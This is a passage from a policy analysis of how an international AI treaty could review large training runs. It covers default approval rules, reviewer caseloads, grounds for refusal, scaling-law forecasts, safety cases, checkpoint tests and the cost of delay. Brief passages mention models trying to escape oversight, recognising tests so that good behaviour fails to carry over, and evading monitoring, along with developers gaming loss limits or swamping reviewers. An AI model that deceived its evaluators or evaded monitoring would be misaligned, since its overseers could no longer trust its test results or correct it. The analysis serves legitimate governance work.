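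This rule protects states with small regulatory agencies, because an overwhelmed ministry does not accept an organism by failing to answer. The exporter is then kept out of only that country's market. Under the same rule for AI, a developer that got no answer from the treaty body could not train the model in any member state. But if silence counted as approval, a dangerous run could start by default, and the harm might also reach countries that had no part in the decision.

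Applied to the imagined run, with its filing on 1 March and its planned start on 29 March, the rules lead to very different results if officials never answer. (MIRI's drafts would prohibit a run of this size, so their rows show only the effect of their rules for silence.)

| Rule | If officials never answer |
|---|---|
| Advance notification | Training starts on 29 March |
| US drug-trial rule | Training may start on 31 March |
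| MIRI's earlier draft, without extensions | Training may start on 31 March |
| China's 60 working days | Training may start in late May |
| Cartagena Protocol, 270-day procedure | Training may not start, although a decision was due by 26 November |
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | Training may not start, and no decision is ever due |

### How many runs would be under review

Whether officials often miss their deadline depends on how many filings they receive and how long each takes. If the treaty body completes reviews as fast as filings arrive, the average number in progress is:

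runs under review = runs filed per day × days of review

The number of filings is hard to predict. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. That total accumulated over several years, and it covers models above the range in which MIRI would require approval (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP). They give no count for models within that range.

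The lower range will probably contain many more runs. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $21,000 in chip time, and sixteen H100 chips can complete twenty such runs in a year. One frontier run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as 10,000 of them. Failed attempts and repeated experiments would also require filings, because the duty to file applies to runs, not finished models.

Three assumed filing rates show the possible range. The lowest, 100 filings a year, equals the upper estimate of the number of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. The second, 1,000, is close to the number of drug-trial applications China received in 2020. The third, 10,000, is the number of small runs that could be done with the computation of one frontier run.

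| Filings per year | Under review if each takes 30 days | If each takes 60 days | If each takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 16 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 164 | 493 |
| 10,000 | 822 | 1,644 | 4,932 |

A body that receives 100 filings a year could review each one individually. With 10,000, it would have to decide about 27 a day, and MIRI's two inspectors would have to be on site for each approval.

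Suppose the treaty body has 36 reviewers, as many as the EU unit that evaluates models. If each filing takes ten working days of staff time and each reviewer works 220 days a year, they can complete 792 reviews a year. If 1,000 filings arrive each year, 208 would be left unreviewed. If silence counted as approval and deadlines could not be extended, about a fifth of all runs would start without a completed review. If runs required written approval, the backlog would pass 600 after three years, and a new applicant would wait more than nine months for its review to begin.

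Tacit approval looks better if officials can study the largest and strangest runs and let routine ones through without a response, as a sensible regulator with a small staff would do anyway. However, a developer that wanted to avoid attention would make its filing look routine, and could also submit hundreds of trivial runs in the same week to keep the reviewers busy. Under written approval, the same filings would delay competitors' runs.

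Fees would discourage this. China's charge for a new drug trial was 192,000 yuan, or about $30,000 at the time. A fee of that size would more than double the cost of a run of 10^22 FLOP but add only about 15 percent to the cost of the translation model. It would therefore deter tiny runs the most, including those by university groups, which might need an exemption. Alternatively, developers could file once for a series of similar experiments.

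Faster review would reduce the caseload by less than the formula suggests, because it attracts more filings. Jia and colleagues compared categories of drugs whose approval times fell by different amounts. In categories where the wait fell by 227 days more, the number of applications in 2018–2021 was 68 percent higher, or about 51 percent higher after they adjusted for other differences between the categories.

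The national totals show the same pattern. Before the reform, with 509 applications a year and 500 days of review, China would have had about 700 new-drug trials under review at any one time. With 1,830 applications in 2021 and 100 days of review, it would have had about 500. The caseload fell by little more than a quarter, even though the wait fell by four-fifths. The comparison is rough because the two totals come from different studies and may not count the same applications. A treaty body that planned its staff from the filings of its first, slow year would still probably hire too few people.

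### When the evaluator misses the deadline

The same problem came up in the American debate over model releases in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would carry out the evaluation within a deadline set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI finished on time, it could recommend safety measures but could not block the release.

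Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that under this rule, the worse CAISI's staff shortage, the more models would be released unevaluated. Khan, who works at the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adds that publishing test results or holding a company liable afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. She proposes either enough funding to complete every evaluation or a different response to a missed deadline, such as a time-limited extension.

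Her criticism applies to any form of tacit approval, but it is more serious for an AI treaty than for the American proposal. She counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so a well-funded CAISI might keep up. A treaty body with MIRI's thresholds could receive hundreds or thousands of filings. However, a missed deadline before training is easier to correct than one before release. Officials who let a run start by default can still pause it if they have the power to issue stop orders, but a company cannot recall every copy of a model the public has downloaded.

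OpenAI's reason for the clause also deserves weight, because without the clause a government could keep a product off the market by not staffing its evaluator. OpenAI wants the deadline to protect the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from each release. Anthropic, a rival developer, accepts a stronger state role. Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a plan modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

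The default also affects whether developers want the reviewers to be well funded. If silence blocks a run, developers lose time whenever the treaty body is short of staff and will press their governments to fund it, whereas a developer that dislikes scrutiny benefits from an underfunded body if silence lets the run proceed. Khan notes that a bill drafted in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts at government salaries, since running the tests takes relatively little computing power. A treaty body would compete for the same people, and would need both American and Chinese experts trusted by their own governments.

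A time-limited extension is better than automatic release, but the treaty would still need a rule for when the extra time runs out. That rule could depend on the size of the run. For the translation model, the treaty could allow one 30-day extension and then let training begin, because an unreviewed small run would probably do limited harm and officials have many others to review. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, silence should not count as permission, but the body should have to give the developer a written answer by a fixed date. That duty would be hard to enforce if the states that caused the delay also heard the complaint, as could happen when a party appealed to MIRI's Executive Council. The complaint would have to go to a panel of other parties with the power to approve or reject the run.

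## Grounds for refusing or changing a run

Officials need a reason to refuse or change a run, and that reason may be procedural, rule-based or predictive. Procedural grounds include missing code or a developer's refusal to let officials read the training data. Rule-based grounds apply when a run exceeds a size limit or uses a technique that the treaty does not permit. Predictive grounds apply when officials expect the finished model to be dangerous or find the developer's safety argument weak. Officials can check procedural and rule-based grounds by reading documents and code. A predictive ground comes closest to the purpose of the treaty, but it requires judging a model that does not exist yet.

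### The grounds in MIRI's draft

Article IV of the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues gives officials several ways to stop a run, with very different amounts of discretion:

| Ground | Kind | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an older model | Rule-based | Little |
| The code uses a technique that is not on the permitted list | Rule-based | Little for inspectors, more for the officials who write the list |
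| Officials get too little access to the data | Procedural | Considerable, because the treaty body decides how much is enough |
| An inspector withholds approval or requires changes | Not specified | Almost unlimited |
| Monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, which can lead to a pause | Evidence from the run itself | Considerable, because Article IV does not define "worrisome" |

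The size limit is the clearest ground. Its rules specify how to count less precise arithmetic, which developers use to save time. Developers must count operations either as performed or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever total is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers cannot halve a run's reported size.

Access to data is a less simple test than it looks, because the treaty body can request any additional documents it likes. An official who wants to block a run can keep asking until the developer fails to produce something. In the earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, lack of access to data is the only ground that Article IV names for denying a run below the size limit.

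The inspectors' power to withhold approval extends beyond the named grounds. They must check the code against the permitted list, but Article IV does not limit them to that check. An inspector could refuse a small run that uses familiar methods because of a suspicion about the finished model, or for no stated reason.

### The permitted-technique list

A single invention can weaken a limit on the size of training runs by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would let a run of 10^24 FLOP stay within the limit and match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP that used older methods.

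MIRI proposes a list of permitted methods, which the treaty body would maintain and apply to every run above 10^22 FLOP. For the translation model of 10^23 FLOP, an inspector would read the training code and compare its methods with the list. If the developer had written a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the inspector could ask for a listed one instead, without having to work out whether the new one was dangerous. An unfamiliar method would also be evidence that somebody had carried out banned research.

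One drawback of the list is that it initially omits all new methods, including those that make models easier to control rather than more capable. The treaty body must predict a method's effects before adding it, so the list requires the same difficult judgement at an earlier stage. This is still an improvement, because the body makes the judgement once for all developers instead of separately for each application.

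Size alone is becoming a weaker ground for refusing a run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier. Under a treaty that allowed refusal only above 10^26 FLOP, most of that year's Claude models would have been permitted.

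### How well developers can forecast loss

MIRI relies on compute limits because it believes nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports this for particular abilities, but developers can forecast some other properties very well.

The most predictable property is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. Lower loss is better. As compute *C* grows, loss usually follows a curve of this form:

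loss = E + A / C^α

*E* is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and *A* and *α* determine how quickly loss approaches it. A developer trains many small models, fits the three values to their results, and extends the curve to the planned run.

*Predict before you train* (2026) tested a closely related formula on models of particle-physics data. The researchers fitted it to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest in the fit. The loss forecasts were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most. The result shows how accurate the method can be when the data and training recipe stay the same, although these were not language models.

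A change in how models are trained can make an outsider's forecast wrong. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026. An official who extended the old trend would have expected only about a seventh of the improvement since February. OpenAI may have predicted the change from its own small experiments, so an official would need the results of those experiments as well as data on past models.

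### From loss to particular abilities

Average scores over many tasks are also fairly predictable. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used smaller models to forecast the accuracy of a language model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. It predicted the loss on each of 17 tasks, converted each loss into an accuracy, and combined the results. The forecast overall score was 0.384, and the actual score was 0.387.

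Researchers at Apple found that they could skip the intermediate step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) relates accuracy *Q* directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side of the formula by the same factor. For example, if a model scores 50 percent at 10^21 FLOP and 60 percent at 10^22, the formula predicts 69 percent at 10^23. The researchers trained models in 130 experiments, fitted the formula to those with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about two percentage points across twelve benchmarks, but 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

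This is the best evidence that officials could use forecasts, but it has two limits that matter for a treaty. First, the researchers left out results less than five points above random guessing because they were too noisy, so if small models cannot perform a dangerous task at all, there are no usable results on which to base a forecast. Second, to forecast the imagined run of 10^26 FLOP from pilot runs no more than 6.7 times smaller, the developer would need pilot runs of up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest of these would exceed the EU's notification threshold, and a strict treaty would require approval for them too.

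Forecasts for single tasks are less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, performance worsened as models grew, rose and then fell, showed no clear trend, or improved suddenly after a long period of failure. Sudden improvement should worry a regulator most, because results from small models would not predict it. The trend on a given task could also change with the experimental set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, it was smooth in one group's experiments and irregular in another's.

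The Apple results do not contradict this, because they cover twelve popular benchmarks and a tightly controlled series of models, whereas Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks and set-ups. Better methods may also narrow the gap. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for a standard formula. But the network relies partly on accuracies researchers have already observed, so it would be more useful to an official monitoring a run than to one deciding whether to let it start.

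Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 model versions. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling on benchmark scores that 98 percent of models should stay under, then checked whether newer models did. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of 98 percent. On difficult mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. They estimated that ceiling at 54 percent for 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for new models, but an official could not assume that it would stay there.

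Reinforcement learning can give models with the same pretraining loss very different capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this training comes after pretraining and so does not affect pretraining loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), his figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. Another model, o3, scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

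None of these studies forecasts whether a model will try to escape oversight or help someone build a weapon. They measure ordinary skills, which are easier to test. A developer can therefore give officials a good forecast of loss and a useful forecast of average performance, but officials should not treat either as a forecast of danger.

### Loss as a limit

A treaty could still base a rule on the most reliable forecast, which is of a model's loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure to inform safety standards. They would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Officials could then refuse any run that was predicted, from the developer's own small experiments, to cross a limit.

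In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing unintended behaviour.

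Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a loss limit could be gamed. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it seem less capable than it was. The three authors would still include a loss limit as one part of a larger system, and they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. A safety case addresses the actual danger, but it leaves much more room for argument than a loss figure, which officials can check.

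### What a safety case would contain

A safety case sets out the possible hazards of a run, how each could cause harm, and the measures against them. Under Scholefield and colleagues' definition, the developer must show that the remaining risk is below a maximum the regulator sets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the ideal rule might be to require international approval of such a case, but it uses compute limits instead because safety science is too undeveloped.

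If a treaty allowed runs of 10^26 FLOP, the imagined developer's case might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence available before training | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not help a novice make a biological weapon | Tests of earlier models, forecasts from smaller ones, removal of biological data | The ability may appear suddenly or during reinforcement learning |
| Nobody will steal the model | Inspection of the data center, its computer security and its staff procedures | A capable state may still break in |
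| The developer will notice danger during training | A test schedule and the results that would trigger a pause | Tests may miss dangers that nobody anticipated |
| Managers will act on a bad result | Records of past decisions, staff interviews, a named person who can stop the run | Commercial pressure may prevail |

Officials can judge the claim about security much better than the claim about abilities. Belfield describes a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND, whose top level is meant to withstand attacks by leading states. When he wrote in September 2024, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A treaty could require a particular level for each size of run. Poor security would then be a rule-based ground for refusal, which inspectors could apply without forecasting anything about the model.

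Evidence about a model's abilities often supports approving a run better than refusing one. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon. Righetti suggests harder tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help. A positive result would be a convincing reason to stop. Before training, though, officials could run that trial only on an earlier model.

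Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose requiring the developer to supply positive evidence of safety. Ideally, the evidence would explain how the system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can yet do this. In practice, the developer would submit a broader risk assessment, and officials would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

### Conditions and checkpoint tests

Officials can correct many defects by requiring changes to a run instead of refusing it. For example, inspectors under MIRI's proposal can require a developer to replace an unlisted technique. In a treaty that allowed larger runs, officials could also ask the developer to remove viral genomes from the data, move the run to a more secure data center or halve its size. Belfield suggests similar powers at the release stage, where regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different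 data.

A useful condition fixes a defect that officials have identified, and inspectors can check whether the developer has met it. Officials could tell the developer to remove 400 specific files, for example, but a condition such as "ensure that the model is safe" identifies no defect, and inspectors couldn't check whether the developer had met it. A condition can also amount to a refusal. If officials cut the imagined run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have no reason to want the model it was allowed to train.

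If officials' doubts are about the finished model, they can let training begin and test checkpoints along the way. They might test the imagined run a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, at about 7, 14 and 22 days. The permission would specify the tests, which results would trigger a pause, and who could order one. MIRI's draft provides for checkpoints on request and for pause orders, but Article IV sets no schedule for the checkpoints or trigger for the pauses. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of government testing institutes would audit models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

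If a test takes three days and training continues meanwhile, the imagined run completes another 10^25 FLOP before the result arrives. Pausing the run during each test avoids this but leaves the chips idle.

Testing a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may also give false reassurance. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions, a gap that later training closes. Testers would therefore have to fine-tune the checkpoint themselves to see what it could become, and test again during reinforcement learning. Recent models can often recognise a test, so good behaviour in one may not carry over to ordinary use.

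The start of reinforcement learning is a natural point for a second decision. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Officials could require the developer to have its environments reviewed first. Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Any of these three could trigger a pause.

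### What follows from weak forecasts

Supporters of advance notification and supporters of prior approval can both cite the weakness of forecasts. Suppose ten of every 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous, and officials, like the examiners imagined earlier, refuse 70 percent of the dangerous runs and 10 percent of the safe ones. They would refuse seven dangerous runs and 99 safe ones, and let three dangerous runs begin.

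A supporter of notification would point to the 99 runs refused by mistake and argue that if more than nine in ten refusals are wrong, officials should wait for the better evidence that becomes available during training. The three dangerous runs that were allowed are an argument for refusal by default. Scher and colleagues favor this approach, arguing that limits should be conservative because reliable forecasts are lacking.

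The choice depends on how likely later checks are to work. Let *d* be the probability that officials detect a dangerous model and stop it before it does harm. As before, *q* is the probability that a run would cause a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it did, and *C* the benefit lost by refusing a safe run. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, it is better to let the run start if:

(1 − d) × q × L < (1 − q) × C

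Suppose a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as losing a safe run. If a run has a 1 percent risk of causing one, checks must succeed more than 90 percent of the time for notification to be better than refusal. At a 10 percent risk, they must succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and at 0.1 percent, almost any check is good enough. Nobody can currently show that checks are 90 percent reliable, because tests are immature and someone might steal a checkpoint before the stop order. People who put the risk of a large run at 1 percent or more therefore have good reason to prefer refusal, while those who put it at 0.1 percent or less have good reason to prefer notification with checks.

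Refusal by default also makes forecasts harder to improve, because officials can compare a forecast with the actual model only if the run goes ahead. Allowing a smaller version of a refused run would provide some of the missing evidence.

### Refusals that serve a competitor

Since the inspectors MIRI proposes represent rival states and each has a veto, any of them could refuse a run to protect their own country's companies. Predictive grounds are the easiest to abuse, because an inspector's claim that a model might become dangerous cannot be disproved if nobody trains it. Rule-based grounds offer some protection, because a limit that blocks American developers also blocks Chinese ones. This protection fails when only one side uses a technique, since the other can keep it off the permitted list without restricting its own developers.

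Published criteria would make such abuse more visible. They should cover size limits, permitted techniques, required security and the test results that justify a pause. The treaty body would have to keep the exact test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass. It could also publish how often each inspector refuses each country's runs.

The treaty should require inspectors to give written reasons for refusing a run, as the Cartagena Protocol requires of states that refuse an import. Inspectors should state the ground for refusal, the evidence for it and any change that would remove the objection. Article IV of MIRI's draft requires inspectors to approve a run in writing but not to explain a refusal. Because an explanation might reveal code or security weaknesses, the developer and its government could receive the full version and the other parties a summary.

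A developer also needs a way to contest the decision. Article IV of the earlier draft allows appeals against delay but mentions none against refusal. An appeal panel could easily decide whether the developer had supplied the data or used a listed technique. It would have much more trouble reviewing a refusal based on a prediction that the model would be unsafe. It could check that the inspector had followed the criteria and treated similar runs alike, but it could not establish that the model would have been safe, and its own forecast would also be uncertain.

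A treaty should restrict refusals based on predictions before they reach an appeal. It could require a majority of independent experts to support the refusal, make officials consider approving the run with conditions first, and end the refusal after six months unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The refusal would have to stay in force during an appeal, as the FDA's clinical holds do.

### Grounds under a notification rule

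Under pure notification, officials cannot refuse a run on any of these grounds, because the developer does not need permission. They can demand missing information or penalise the developer for leaving it out, but the run may start on the announced date.

Developers who give notice of a run must still obey the treaty's other limits. If the treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, the run is illegal even if the notice is complete, and the developer's government must prevent it. The same is true of a run that uses a banned technique, although a notice without code would not reveal the technique. A treaty can therefore enforce fixed rules without an approval procedure, as long as inspectors can check whether the notices are true.

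Under notification, officials who are worried about a run that breaks no rule must wait for evidence, such as a bad test result, a theft or an incident. They can then issue a stop order, if the treaty gives them that power, or ask the home government to act under its own laws. Compared with prior approval, they mainly lose the power to refuse a run before training because of a prediction, which is the ground for refusal that has the weakest evidence behind it and is easiest to abuse.

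Advance notification also gives up a useful power that officials have under prior approval, which is to stop a developer from starting a run until it shows its data. A developer that only has to give notice can begin training while officials are still asking. Negotiators could close this gap by making a notice valid only when it is complete, but the official who decides whether it is complete could then hold up the run, which would bring back part of an approval rule.

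## What waiting for approval costs

A sixty-day review does not necessarily delay a training run by sixty days. The developer can keep preparing while officials read its filing, so it loses time only if their answer comes after the date on which it planned to start:

added delay = max(0, review time − time between complete filing and planned start)

The cost to the developer is then:

cost = added delay × (value of idle chips per day + value lost per day by finishing later) + cost of preparing the filing

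The developer of the hypothetical 10^26 FLOP training run submits its filing on 1 March and plans to start training on 29 March, so officials have 28 days to review it without delaying the run. A 60-day review would delay the start by 32 days, and a 30-day review would delay it by two.

### The price of idle chips

At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so leaving them idle for thirty days costs $144 million. Current prices are higher and vary by contract type. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. *AI Cloud pricing*, from the cloud company Nebius, lists $4.50 for chips rented without a commitment.

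| H100 price | Per chip-hour | One idle day | 32 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $4.8 million | $154 million |
| One-year contract, April 2026 (middle of the range) | $2.40 | $5.8 million | $184 million |
| Market price, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $7.1 million | $227 million |
| Nebius list price without a commitment | $4.50 | $10.8 million | $346 million |

A developer that needs 100,000 chips would normally sign a long contract at a lower rate, so the last row is probably too high. If the developer owns its chips, the rental price still approximates what it could have earned by renting them out. The number of chips is realistic, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 at its Texas site to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

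Prices for newer chips are less certain. EconoTimes puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour, while SemiAnalysis gives $3.68. A B200 performs a little more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, so the hypothetical run would need about 44,000 of them, and an idle day would cost between $3.9 million and $10 million.

At the November price, 32 idle days cost slightly more than the $207 million of chip time in the run itself. This comparison holds at any price, because the developer pays the same hourly rate whether the chips are training or waiting:

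idle cost / chip cost of the run = added delay / length of the run

For the imagined run, that is 32/29, or about 1.1.

Few developers would leave so many chips idle for a month. They could use the chips to serve existing models to customers, run experiments or continue training an older model. If this work recovered 80 percent of the chips' value, the idle cost would fall from $227 million to $45 million. Demand makes this plausible, at least in a market like that of early 2026, when on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April.

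A shortage helps a developer less if it gives up its rented chips while it waits. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips would not release them, even after prices rose. A developer that let 100,000 chips go in March might not get them back on 30 April, or might have to pay more. Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. That increase would add about $46 million to the cost of the imagined run, which uses 70 million chip-hours.

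### The value of finishing sooner

The value lost by finishing later is harder to estimate because developers do not publish what a day's head start is worth. Suppose the new model would earn $10 million a day more than the one it replaces. If a competitor will release something better on a fixed date, each day of delay loses a day of those extra earnings, and a 32-day delay would cost $320 million.

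If competitors have to wait equally long, the whole period of sales moves back by 32 days. The developer gets the same income later, so it mainly loses interest. A year of sales at $10 million a day is worth $3.65 billion. At 10 percent annual interest, receiving that sum 32 days late costs about $32 million, a tenth of the loss when competitors do not wait.

The table combines these estimates for the imagined run, based on the November chip price and an assumed cost of $5 million to prepare an application.

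| Circumstances | Added delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day review, chips idle, competitors do not wait | 32 days | $552 million |
| 60-day review, other work recovers 80% of the chips' value, competitors do not wait | 32 days | $370 million |
| 60-day review, other work recovers 80%, competitors wait too | 32 days | $82 million |
| 30-day review, chips idle, competitors do not wait | 2 days | $39 million |
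| 60-day review, developer files 60 days ahead | None | $5 million |
| Advance notification | None | $1 million |

Waiting for prior approval of the same run can therefore cost its developer anywhere from $5 million to more than $500 million. Chip prices account for little of this range. Filing earlier reduces the cost far more than cheaper chips would, and so does applying the rule to competitors.

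The earlier guess of $1 million for notification is deliberately high, but it leaves out the risk of a stop order. A ten-day pause mid-training would idle all the chips without warning and cost about $71 million. If officials paused one run in twenty for that long, pauses would cost an average of $3.5 million per run. Notification would still be much cheaper than a review that delays the start, but it could cost nearly as much as a review that finishes on time.

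### Filing before the design is final

Erben and colleagues estimated that developers settle the final configuration only days to two weeks before training, so they cannot always file sixty days ahead. If the treaty body accepts a filing as complete only when it contains that configuration, and the developer has it ten days before the planned start, a sixty-day review delays training by fifty days, however well the developer plans.

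The developer could instead file a preliminary plan 60 days ahead. But suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it will make a major change ten days before the start, which would restart the review and delay the run by 50 days. The average delay is then 15 days (0.3 × 50), much shorter than a certain delay of 50 days, though the developer must still reserve its chips without knowing whether it will be able to use them.

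Restarting the review also discourages late improvements, including those to safety. A team might discover a week before training that a new filter would remove more data about dangerous pathogens. If adopting the filter meant another sixty days of review, the team would be tempted to keep the old one.

A treaty could avoid this by approving a range of designs. The permission might set a maximum amount of compute, name the data sources and list the training methods. The developer could then make changes within those limits by sending a notice. If a change went beyond the limits, officials would review only that change. MIRI's inspectors would similarly agree in advance on small adjustments. The range would have to be narrow enough for officials to know what they were approving, so a permission for "any language model below 10^26 FLOP" would be too broad.

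Belfield argues that early filing is a modest burden for the parts of a run that companies plan well ahead anyway, such as security arrangements and testing plans. The burden is heavier for the training recipe, which depends on experiments that may finish only weeks before the run. Officials could therefore review the application in parts, starting with the data center's security and ending with the recipe.

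### Reviews that last longer than training

A thirty-day review, like the one in MIRI's earlier draft, takes about as long as the imagined run but ten times as long as the three-day translation run. Small projects also tend to have less planning time to fit a review into. The next table assumes that developers file 28 days before a large run and seven days before a small one.

| Run | Training time | Added delay | Idle cost compared with the run's chip cost |
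|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP on 16 chips | 18 days | 23 days | 1.3 times |
| 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 chips | 3 days | 23 days | 8 times |
| 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 2 days | 7% |
| 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 292 days | 2 days | 0.7% |

The developer of the translation model could rent its 1,000 chips after it had permission, so it would not pay for them to sit idle for 23 days. It would still have to pay its staff. If a team of ten costing $10,000 a day had no other work, the wait would cost $230,000, more than the $207,000 of chip time.

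Delays add up when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a laboratory plans ten three-day experiments and needs a day after each to study the result and design the next. Without review, the series takes 40 days. If each experiment needs its own 30-day review, and the laboratory cannot apply for approval until it has seen the previous result, the series takes 340 days. The same rule would delay a single large run by at most 30 days.

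Requiring approval for smaller runs would also slow large ones indirectly. A developer planning a 10^26 FLOP run has to test its design on smaller models before it can settle the final configuration, and a pilot run with 1 percent of the final compute would use 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty required approval for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, the developer might wait months for permission to run pilots before it could complete its main application.

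One remedy is to approve a series of experiments together, with a limit on their total compute and a list of the settings the laboratory may vary. Review would then delay the ten experiments by thirty days in total. Officials could also exempt pilot runs for a larger run that they will review anyway. Both remedies would make it easier to disguise forbidden research as routine testing, so inspectors would need to check the results of some experiments afterwards.

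### Competitors, newcomers and large firms

Competitors would have to wait too only if their countries joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a 32-day delay imposed only on American developers would use up more than a sixth of their lead. If Chinese developers faced the same review, the lead would stay roughly the same.

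Developers subject to the same approval rules can face different delays. Suppose two developers both file 28 days before their planned start, and officials answer one in 20 days and the other in 60. The first starts on time and gains 32 days on the second. Under a treaty run by rival states, the developer that waited longer would suspect favouritism, even if its application was only more complicated. The treaty body could reduce this advantage by collecting applications for a month and announcing all its decisions on one date. Some developers would then wait longer than necessary, but none would gain a head start from a faster review.

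Critics of licensing often argue that it favours large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue. A fixed application cost is also proportionally larger for small runs. An application costing $50,000 would add 0.02 percent to the chip cost of the imagined run but about 240 percent to that of a run of 10^22 FLOP. Large firms can also fill idle chips more easily, because they have existing models to serve and other projects under way. A start-up training its first model may have neither. If it had raised $500 million, 32 idle days at the November price would use 45 percent of that.

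The usual reply is that small firms never reach the threshold. Belfield argues that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, that each does one or two a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. He expects international oversight to concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies.

His reply works for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but fails at 10^22, which university groups can reach. Even at the higher threshold, a well-funded newcomer may be less able to wait than an established company, so review could protect established companies from the few firms able to challenge them. A reliable deadline for review would help newcomers most, since they could schedule their chip contracts to start after it.

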